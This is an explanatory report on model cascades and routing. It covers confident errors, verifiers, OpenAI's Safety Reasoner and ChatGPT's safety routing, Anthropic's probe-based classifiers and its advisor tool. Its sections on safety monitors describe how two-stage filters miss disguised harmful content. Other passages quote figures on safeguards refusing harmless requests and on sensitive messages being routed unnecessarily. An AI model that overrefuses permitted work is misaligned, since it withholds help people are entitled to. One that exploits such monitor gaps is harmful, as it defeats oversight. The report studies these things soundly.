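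Large models also make confident errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% to 83% of the answers for which it rated its confidence at 90 or above, and its average rating for those answers was over 98. In a cascade, nobody checks the large model's answer, so its mistakes go uncorrected.

The large model also might not correct a confident error if it saw one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a very cheap grading model called Jev as the first stage, followed by one of three language models. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The cascades cut costs but never beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points.

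### Other ways to choose the cases

A system can ask the small model the same question several times and escalate if the answers differ, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Pishehvar and colleagues took ten answers per question from a small model on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Disagreement among the answers identified the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and the cascade was up to nine points more accurate than one that escalated the same number of questions at random.

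Ten answers cost ten times as much as one, though, and the system pays for them on every question. If a large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times as much as a small-model one, $k$ samples with escalation rate $e$ are cheaper than always using the large model only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-e}.$$

With ten samples and 10% escalation, the large model has to cost more than 11 times as much as the small one for the system to save money. In the earlier illustration it cost 10 times as much, so the sampling alone would use up the whole saving. Sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, sampled three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions. All three supported the wrong answer in 4 of one model's 9 errors and 2 of another's 8, though these counts are very small.

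A separate verifier can check a small model's answers without relying on that model's confidence in them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a verifier for Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, without showing it the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. On harder mathematics, the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of that model's answers overall when only 39% were wrong. The large model would therefore have to answer nearly half the questions.

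Errors that the verifier accepts don't appear in the operator's records. When Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of its rejected answers, the training raised its true error rate to as much as 32%, while the rate estimated from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed near 3%. An operator can get an independent estimate by having people check a random sample of the answers that were never escalated.

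Wang and colleagues trained a router to estimate the quantity in the escalation rule directly. From the small model's output, the router predicted the chance that the large model would correct an error and the chance that it would change a right answer to a wrong one. It then escalated the questions where the first chance exceeded the second by the most. With half the questions escalated, accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for the large model alone.

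That result needs confirming, because the gain amounts to about 13 questions and the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that when 25% of questions were escalated, the large model corrected 69% of them. That would be 17% of all questions, but the large model could correct only 12.4%. The cascade also took about 15% more computing time than the large model alone, because the two models are so close in size.

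Results for trained routers in general are mixed. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a router for a pool of models, and the system scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 at 31.6% lower cost. But *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on the same models and questions, and several of them, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not beat using the best single model for every question.

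## OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and ChatGPT's safety routing

A cascade can also select cases by subject instead of by the small model's confidence. A company may want a stronger model to review every conversation about dangerous viruses or suicide, even when the small model's confidence is high. OpenAI has built two systems that work this way. In one, small classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) pick out content on sensitive subjects, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner judges whether it breaks OpenAI's rules. In the other, which started in September 2025, ChatGPT handed emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, which wrote the reply.

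### Reading the policy at run time

To build a conventional safety classifier, people write a policy, label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under it, and train the classifier on the labeled examples. The classifier learns roughly how to separate safe from unsafe content without being given the policy itself. It is fast and needs little compute, but its parameters encode the policy only implicitly, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

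Suppose the furniture shop has trained a classifier to catch dangerous assembly advice in its chat replies. The shop then learns that one of its bookcases can tip over unless the customer screws it to the wall. The classifier learned from older examples that labelled "You can leave out the wall bracket" as harmless. The shop has to relabel those examples, collect more and retrain the classifier, and the bad advice gets through until the retraining is finished.

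OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that Safety Reasoner takes the policy and the content together. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. With a model like this, the shop could add a sentence about the bookcase to its policy, and the model would apply it to the next reply. This helps most with new harms, because nobody has had time to label thousands of examples of them. OpenAI also recommends the approach for subjects that are too subtle for a small classifier.

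OpenAI relies on this flexibility when it launches a product. It starts with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. Elsewhere it sometimes runs in the background, so the user gets a reply without waiting and OpenAI can step in afterwards, though the user may have read the reply by then.

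### Training and test scores

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning. It gave the model a policy and some content, and rewarded it when its verdict matched the judgment of human experts. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI model's judgments instead. Once trained, Safety Reasoner can judge far more content than the experts could.

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models built on the same approach, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can run them with their own policy. For instance, a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating.

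OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the gpt-oss-safeguard models with Safety Reasoner, the general gpt-oss models they started from, and gpt-5-thinking, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. In the first test, each item comes with several policies at once, and a model gets credit only if it applies all of them correctly. The other two tests use public collections of labelled text and the score $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged items that are harmful and recall $R$ is the share of harmful items that the model flags.

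| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look poor mainly because the scoring is strict. If every item came with ten policies and a model's errors on them were independent, a model with 93.7% accuracy on each policy would score 52.2%, as Safety Reasoner did, and one with about 92% accuracy would score 43.2%, as gpt-5-thinking did.

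OpenAI finds it especially surprising that its small open models beat gpt-5-thinking on this test. But the 20-billion-parameter model leads by only 0.4 points, and with no reported margin of error, it is safer to treat that as a tie. The 120-billion-parameter model's 3.1-point lead is more convincing, but gpt-5-thinking beat both open models on ToxicChat.

Training the original gpt-oss models for the task raised the first score by 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger. The larger model, which is six times the size, scored 0.4 points higher than the smaller one before that training and 2.7 points higher after it. So training a supervisor to apply policies seems to matter much more here than its size.

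OpenAI has seen conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. A company could reasonably start with a reasoning model when a harm first appears, then train a dedicated classifier once the policy has settled and it has enough labelled cases.

The written reasoning helps a developer understand why the model flagged something, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it, and it can include invented content or language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. For example, it might include the statement that a reply "violates the rule on wall fixings" when a shop's policy has no such rule, so the shop manager would need to check that the rule exists.

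A reviewer also reads text by people who want to influence its verdict. In OpenAI's chat tests, the two open models were usually worse than the originals at following a developer's instruction when a user's message conflicted with it. The smaller model passed one such test 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its original. These tests are only indirect evidence about reviewing, because OpenAI does not intend the models for chat.

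### What the first filter misses

Running a reasoning model on everything would cost too much and take too long, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. They only detect the subject, which is easier than judging whether a particular answer is dangerous. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts that they will also pass on plenty of harmless material.

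Harmful content has to get past only one of the two stages. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful content that the filter passes on, and $r_2$ the share of what it passes on that the reviewer catches. The recall of the whole system is

$$R = r_1 r_2.$$

If the filter flags 98% of harmful messages and the reviewer catches 95% of those, the system catches $0.98 \times 0.95 = 93.1\%$. Out of 10,000 harmful messages, the filter misses 200, and the reviewer misses 490 of the remaining 9,800. A perfect reviewer would catch those 490 and bring the total to 98%, but it would never receive the 200 that the filter missed.

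Those 200 are probably not a random sample either. A topic filter misses messages that don't look like its topic, and people with bad intentions have a reason to disguise their messages.

OpenAI published figures for a system of this kind in its 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use tools. A small classifier first decided whether a user's message, the result of a tool call or a reply concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning model classified the content using a written taxonomy that separates weapons-related help from high-risk and low-risk scientific information, and the system blocked replies in the dangerous categories. The system covered all of the agent's traffic.

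| Stage | What it had to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous content among difficult biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but that is not an estimate of the system's recall in use. OpenAI had filled the reasoning model's test with hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed, so the model should do better on ordinary cases. The topic classifier's recall was measured on biology in general, using machine-made labels, and dangerous conversations may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest.

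The first stage's low precision adds little work for the reasoning model. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages concern biology and the published figures hold. The filter passes on 9,600 of them, along with about 3,400 messages about other things. The reasoning model then reads 13,000 messages, or 1.3% of the traffic. OpenAI could lower the filter's threshold to catch some of the 400 biology messages it misses, but the reasoning model would then have to read more messages.

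Mistakes by the second stage matter more because they block replies to the user. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate uses in order to catch more dangerous ones.

The filter also limits how quickly the system can respond to a new harm. Suppose the furniture shop has a filter that passes on replies about chemicals and injuries, and then adds the sentence about the bookcase to its policy. A reply about wall brackets mentions neither subject, so it never reaches the reviewer to be checked against the new rule. If the filter already covers the subject of a new harm, the shop only has to edit the policy. Otherwise it needs a new filter, or has to send every reply to the reviewer for a while.

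For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI described the same two-stage design for cybersecurity, with a second stage similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Anthropic's cheaper first stage

Anthropic arrived at a similar design from the opposite starting point. Its earlier safety classifiers screened all of Claude's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that they had added 23.7% to compute costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. OpenAI's 16% is a share of the total, equivalent to adding about 19% to everything else. The two companies' costs were therefore of the same order, although their systems covered different products and risks.

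Anthropic first replaced its separate classifiers for requests and replies with one that reads both together. This caught more harmful exchanges, since a reply can look harmless when read without the request, but it used 50% more compute. Anthropic then added a first stage that needs little compute and sent only the exchanges it flagged to the combined classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads Claude's activations. If $h$ is the list of these numbers, the probe computes a score

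$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Claude has already computed $h$ in order to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no work. A suspicious score sends the exchange to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier, which makes the final judgment. Anthropic found that each of these catches things the other misses.

| | Earlier classifiers | Two-stage system |
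|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |

That is a fall from 3,800 to 500 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model. The same safeguard could add more than 1% to the cost of a cheaper model.

Both savings follow from the order of the stages. The new system refuses a harmless request only if both stages flag it, so the false alarm rates multiply just as the recalls do. Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those. The combined rate is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$. If the second stage costs a fifth as much as running Claude and reads 5% of exchanges, it adds 1% to the bill. (These inputs are invented to show how such totals can arise.)

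Anthropic compares the escalation to passing a request up to a manager. A false alarm used to mean a refusal, but now a false alarm by the probe uses some computing and the user normally never notices, so Anthropic can make the probe more sensitive. OpenAI has since adopted a related technique, adding activation-reading classifiers to its defences against cyberattacks starting with GPT-5.6.

### ChatGPT changes models in mid-conversation

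OpenAI's routing of emotional conversations has no second stage of this kind. Once the system decides a message is sensitive, a different model answers it.

OpenAI introduced the router with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and users disliked it almost immediately. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many felt they could no longer control which model they were talking to. Some had come to treat an earlier model as a friend or a therapist. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for paying customers.

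OpenAI faced a wrongful-death lawsuit after a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT for months died by suicide, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The article also describes cases in which ChatGPT went along with users' delusions.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and are harder to persuade to break them.

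OpenAI began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in the last weekend of September. On 28 September, after what he called strong reactions, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that routing happened message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

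Within days, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It then routed sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant from people using a non-reasoning model or automatic model selection. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gives speed as the reason. The company again told users that ChatGPT would identify the active model on request, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*.

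The change makes it harder to describe the routing as a large model helping a small one. OpenAI first justified the routing by the advantages of long reasoning, but a month later it was sending many of the same messages to GPT-5 Instant, a model that answers quickly. GPT-5 Instant qualified because OpenAI had recently trained it on conversations about distress. This is consistent with the results for gpt-oss-safeguard, where training for the task also mattered more than size.

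### What users objected to

The most common complaint was that ChatGPT switched models without telling users. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that users could find out only if they suspected a switch and asked. It also noted that the scope had grown from "acute distress" in the announcement to any sensitive or emotional topic in Turley's explanation. One user's technical analysis found that harmless personal messages and questions about ChatGPT's own personality often went to a stricter model. In *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, heise online wrote that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

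The complaints returned later that autumn, when OpenAI held a question-and-answer session on Reddit about GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported that the session drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. People who had chosen GPT-4o were getting answers with a label showing that another model had retried them. The label let some users see the switch, but it did little to calm them. They said that fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game or grumbling about work could trigger it.

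Several users said the stricter models made ChatGPT worse for the people they were supposed to protect. Some neurodivergent users who had relied on it to organise their thoughts found its sudden caution disruptive. Others asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn the router off, a broader remedy than a right to contest a particular decision. OpenAI staff answered only a few of the questions. The company responded to the criticism as a whole by saying it had "a lot of feedback to work on" and would get right to it.

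The Decoder cautions that Reddit's OpenAI forum attracts unusually engaged users. Most people never choose a model, so the router did not override any choice they had made. The complaints show that the switch misfired for some people, but not how often.

### Why false alarms cost more when a model takes over

Most switches were probably unnecessary, judging by a rough calculation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, or about 22 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

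Safety Reasoner can work with a detector like that because it checks the flagged content before anything happens to it. If the content is fine, the original reply goes through unchanged. With routing, all 9,995 people get a reply from a model they may not have chosen, even if the first model would have answered well. The escalation rule for cascades still applies, but the downsides of escalating now include annoying people who didn't need it, as well as the extra computing.

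OpenAI nevertheless had a good reason to prefer a new reply over a verdict. Blocking works when the right response is to withhold something, such as instructions for making a weapon. But someone who has just told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts needs a good answer, and an error message could do harm. The two methods can also work together. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner for self-harm too, and its classifications help determine how ChatGPT should respond.

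The choice also affects speed. A reviewer can check a reply after the user has received it, but a replacement model has to write its answer while the user waits. That may explain why OpenAI was soon willing to give up long reasoning for a faster response.

Verdicts are also easier to check than replies, because OpenAI can compare a classification with an expert's label and calculate recall and precision. With routing, the first model never writes its reply, so OpenAI can't compare it with the second model's. Even when clinicians had a reply to judge in OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was desirable.

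### Effects on the quality of replies

No published experiment isolates the effect of the routing. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's evaluation of the October update to GPT-5, because ChatGPT also routed many sensitive messages to that model. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the updated model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare the updated model with the previous version of GPT-5.

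| Subject | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the more useful evidence. If the router switched a GPT-4o user who wrote about suicide to the updated GPT-5, that user would be about half as likely to get a response that clinicians considered undesirable, at least in conversations as hard as the ones tested. This is a large benefit for the people the router correctly identified.

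The automated scores are less convincing, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to do well on what the guides cover without doing equally well on what they leave out. OpenAI also built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

OpenAI also estimates that responses falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in actual use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. For self-harm, it attributes the drop to both the new model and "additional safeguards". Routing may have contributed, but OpenAI did not measure by how much.

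All these figures cover only replies to people who really were in difficulty. They leave out people whose distress the router missed, and people who were only complaining about work and got a more guarded answer. OpenAI could measure the effect on the second group by having the original model also answer a sample of the switched messages, without showing users those answers, and asking raters to compare the two replies without knowing which model wrote each.

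### Whether the routing continues

By May 2026, OpenAI had added a different way for one model to help another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and the model already talking to the user takes them into account. For example, if someone mentions wanting to hurt a neighbour and a week later asks in a new conversation when the neighbour's street is quiet, the question looks innocent without the earlier remark.

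In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for threats to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. These tests also used deliberately difficult cases. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This avoids the sudden change of voice that people had complained about.

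An error in one of the notes can affect later conversations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, which should limit the harm from such errors.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for sensitive messages in late 2026. OpenAI did not mention switching when it announced the summaries, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 contain no entry on safety routing. By then, chats on most paid plans ran mainly on GPT-6 Sol, and those on the Free and Go plans on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI had also been withdrawing the older models whose users objected most strongly to being moved. Its *Model Release Notes* list the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May. With fewer old models available, users have fewer choices that a router could override,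 so the dispute may have faded without OpenAI settling it.

Any such system still depends on detecting that something is wrong. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported a test of the alerts that ChatGPT is meant to send to parents, which are separate from the routing. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. Messages that explicit should be the easiest to detect, but the automatic detector may not have been what failed, because trained staff review possible cases before a parent is alerted.

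## Anthropic's advisor tool: a small model decides when to ask

Anthropic's advisor tool, released on 9 April 2026, has a small model handle the whole task and lets it consult a large one along the way, whereas ChatGPT's safety router passed a message from one model to another. No confidence threshold triggers the consultation, so the large model runs only if the small one calls it. The large model's reply is advice that the small model can decline to follow.

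The tool is meant for agents, models that work through a long task on their own, opening files, running commands or searching the web. Anthropic's launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), describes the large model's reply as a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The large model uses no tools and writes nothing for the user.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose the furniture shop wants a program that sends out several refunds at once and finishes those already under way before it shuts down. Programmers call this a worker pool with graceful shutdown. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, uses one as its example. With the prompt that Anthropic suggests for coding, the work might go like this:

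1. The small model reads the shop's existing code but writes nothing yet.
2. It calls the adviser. The call is empty, because the small model chooses only the moment. Anthropic's server copies the whole conversation to the large model, including the instructions, the files and results so far, and the small model's own text.
3. The large model reasons privately and sends back a few hundred words. In the documentation's example, it warns that the tricky part is the work still in progress at shutdown. The program should first stop taking new jobs and then wait for the workers to finish.
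4. The small model writes the code and runs some tests.
5. It saves the file, calls the adviser again to check the result, and then reports that the job is done.

The advice is short, but the large model has to read the whole conversation before giving it. If the conversation is 30,000 tokens long and the adviser is Opus 5.5, reading it costs 12 cents, and 1,600 tokens of reasoning and advice cost about 3 cents more. Haiku 5.5 could read the same conversation 50 times for that money, so the advice can hardly save enough of Haiku's work to cover its own cost. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, and a plan that helps it avoid a few mistakes may bring the total below the cost of using Sonnet alone. In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) therefore recommends measuring cost per task instead of cost per token.

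### Asking up or delegating down

In the more common design, a large model plans the work, splits it up and hands the pieces to smaller models. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried both arrangements. It first gave its small coding model, SWE-1.5, a "smart friend" tool for consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that this saved time and money, but that SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at deciding when to ask or what to ask. Its successor did better, though still not as well as Cognition wanted. The tool did work well between leading models from different companies, which could consult each other on what each did best.

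In Cognition's later system, Devin Fusion, a leading model plans and makes the difficult decisions, then delegates the coding to a cheaper model. In AI Engineer's account of its 2026 World's Fair, Yan says this saves 40% for Fable-level results. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* adds that each call to an adviser meant resending the full conversation at full price, while in the newer system each model keeps its own stored copy. Anthropic now offers storage for the adviser too, but it saves money only from about the third call in a conversation.

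Yan found that models that delegate work tend to give overly detailed instructions about code they don't know well, and to leave out context their workers need. A large planner can recognise a hard task but may not have seen the files. If a small model runs the task, it has seen the files but may not recognise that the task is too hard for it.

### What the launch figures measure

The most impressive result is on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% correctly by itself and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 advising, a gain of about 270 questions, which is far too many to be due to chance. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 alone, which implies about 58% for Sonnet, but it cost 85% less per task.

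On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, advice from Opus raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 points and cut its cost per task by 11.9%. The gain, averaged over five trials, is about eight problems. But Anthropic's footnotes show that the two runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone could reason at length before acting, while Sonnet with the adviser had that reasoning turned off and used Anthropic's suggested coding prompt.

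Some of the saving may therefore come from turning off reasoning, since reasoning uses tokens. The effect on the score is harder to guess. Turning off reasoning probably lowers the score, so the advice could be worth more than 2.7 points, but the prompt may have contributed some of the gain.

The Haiku comparison is cleaner, since both runs had reasoning turned off and the advised run did not use the coding prompt. The same is true of Sonnet on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where advice also raised the score and lowered the cost. So advice can probably improve scores and cut costs together, even if the coding figures don't measure its effect exactly.

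Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports a later result with newer models, in which Sonnet 5, advised by Fable 5, came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, at 63% of the price.

### Which models can advise which

An adviser must be at least as capable as both the model it advises and Sonnet 4.6. Even Haiku 5.5 now appears on some lists of permitted advisers.

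Anthropic recommends the tool to developers who use Sonnet for complex tasks. Adding Opus as the adviser should keep the total cost similar or lower it, while adding Fable should improve quality most. Haiku with an adviser should cost more than Haiku alone, but less than using a larger model for the whole task. The benefit shrinks as the small model's ability approaches the adviser's.

The tool is a poor fit for single questions (which need no planning), for work in which every step needs the large model, and for products whose users already choose their own balance of cost and quality. Most of the furniture shop's chats are single questions, so its programmers would get more out of the tool than its customers would.

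Developers can't read the advice when Opus 5.5 is the advisor, because Anthropic sends it to them encrypted and only the small model sees it in plain text. The older Opus 4.8 returns readable advice, so a developer who wants to know why the small model changed its approach may have to use Opus 4.8 instead.

### Asking too seldom or too late

Small models often fail to ask for help when they should, particularly in coding. In Anthropic's tests, reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor if it hadn't done so in its first turn raised its pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly worsened Opus's results.

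Reminders can also come too early. Haiku called the adviser immediately after a reminder in 98% of runs, and Sonnet did in 74%, whether or not they had read enough to get useful advice. When a model would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn to call, a reminder before its second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A strict rule to consult the adviser before changing any file raised Haiku's coding results by about 7.5 points but lowered its results on a browsing test by about 4 points.

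Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, compared several ways of choosing the moment. A fast Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised. Their own method, ARIA, uses a small table outside both models. It sorts each moment into one of 24 situations by how far the task has got, whether the latest results contain an error, and whether the adviser has already helped. From finished training tasks, it learns in which situations a consultation raises

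$$G = Y - \kappa N,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, $N$ is the number of consultations and $\kappa$ is the price put on each one. If $\kappa$ is 0.02, a single consultation is worth having when it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

The table gives results on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each attempted three times.

| Who chooses when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost of the test |
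|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: small model alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The model coordinating the work | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Fixed schedule based on Anthropic's advice | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Nobody: large model alone | none | 62.0% | $45.90 |

The coordinating model got the same result with a sixth as many consultations, so each one seems to have helped far more. This suggests that it chose when to ask better than chance would. Its main fault on these tasks was that it seldom asked.

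It also asked late, making 76% of its requests on a customer-service test in the last third of the task, compared with 7% for ARIA. It solved 87.5% of those tasks and ARIA solved 93.3%. On the programming tasks, ARIA made more than half of its own consultations just before delivering the result, so no single schedule suits both kinds of work. ARIA's lead over the fixed schedule is less certain than its lead over the coordinating model, because it amounts to 10 of 150 programming attempts and ARIA and the fixed schedule tied on Terminal-Bench.

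### Asking when it cannot help

Other models ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Each model could answer for itself or lose points to use an expert's answer. A right answer earned one point. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking loses 0.1 points, a model following the escalation rule for cascades should ask when it is less than 70% confident. At the largest deduction, a model that asked scored at most −0.5 points even when the expert was right, while a model that gave its own wrong answer scored zero. All seven models still asked, in 21% to 94% of trials.

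The models asked more often when they were less confident, but they barely adjusted for the expert's accuracy. Raising the accuracy of a free expert from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the increase was never more than 6. The scoring points existed only in the prompt, and a model trained to get answers right may not respond much to them. Even so, a developer who wants to limit spending should rely on the tool's cap on calls rather than on telling the small model what each call costs.

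In another test with eight models, an outside rule chose between the model's answer and the expert's. It scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version of the rule that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did about as well, so most of the gain came from correctly calculating which answer to choose.

### Missing files and ignored advice

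Anthropic's server forwards the whole conversation to the adviser, so the small model can't misdescribe the problem in its question. If the small model has written "I have issued your refund" without calling the payment system, the adviser can see that it made no call.

However, the adviser can't see files the small model never opened. Yan gives the example of a question that depends on such a file. A useful reply would tell the small model to read the file and ask again, but large models often made up theories instead. Anthropic's adviser has no tools, so it can't open the file itself.

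A small model may also fail to act on good advice. In Sowietzki and colleagues' programming test, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures, or about 45 of 78 failed attempts. Human checks confirmed that the small model had received relevant advice and not acted on it, though following it might not have solved every task. When the coordinating model chose when to ask, ignored advice was not the main cause of any of its failures. Perhaps models are more likely to follow advice they have asked for, but this model also had much less advice to ignore, since there was fewer than one consultation for every two tasks.

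Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the small model to give the advice "serious weight" and to depart from it only if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts it. If the small model's own findings conflict with the advice, it should raise this in another call to the adviser. Allowing for disagreement is sensible because the adviser can be wrong, but the less capable model still has to judge which of them is right.

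### When a small adviser does better

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to advise an agent. They stopped the agent partway through a task and had the adviser write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then finished the task once with each piece, and they rewarded the adviser for advice that led to success. In the main tests, the agent decided when to ask for advice.

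The table shows success on questions that require evidence from several passages. Kimi K3 is a much larger model with no special training as an adviser.

| Agent | No adviser | Kimi K3 advising | Trained 4B adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |

Kimi K3's advice made the stronger agent worse on these questions. Kimi K3 solved only 38.6% of them alone, so it was weaker than the agent at this task, although it is the larger model. On airline customer service, its advice lowered the 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 74.4% to 62.5%, but on retail customer service, its advice raised the rate from 50.3% to 59.7%. A developer would do well to test an adviser on the actual task before trusting its general ranking.

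Training the 4-billion-parameter agent produced a 49.7% success rate, slightly better than training an adviser for it. Adding a trained adviser to the trained agent raised the rate to 63.6%, so a company can both teach a small model and advise it.

### Advice without a request

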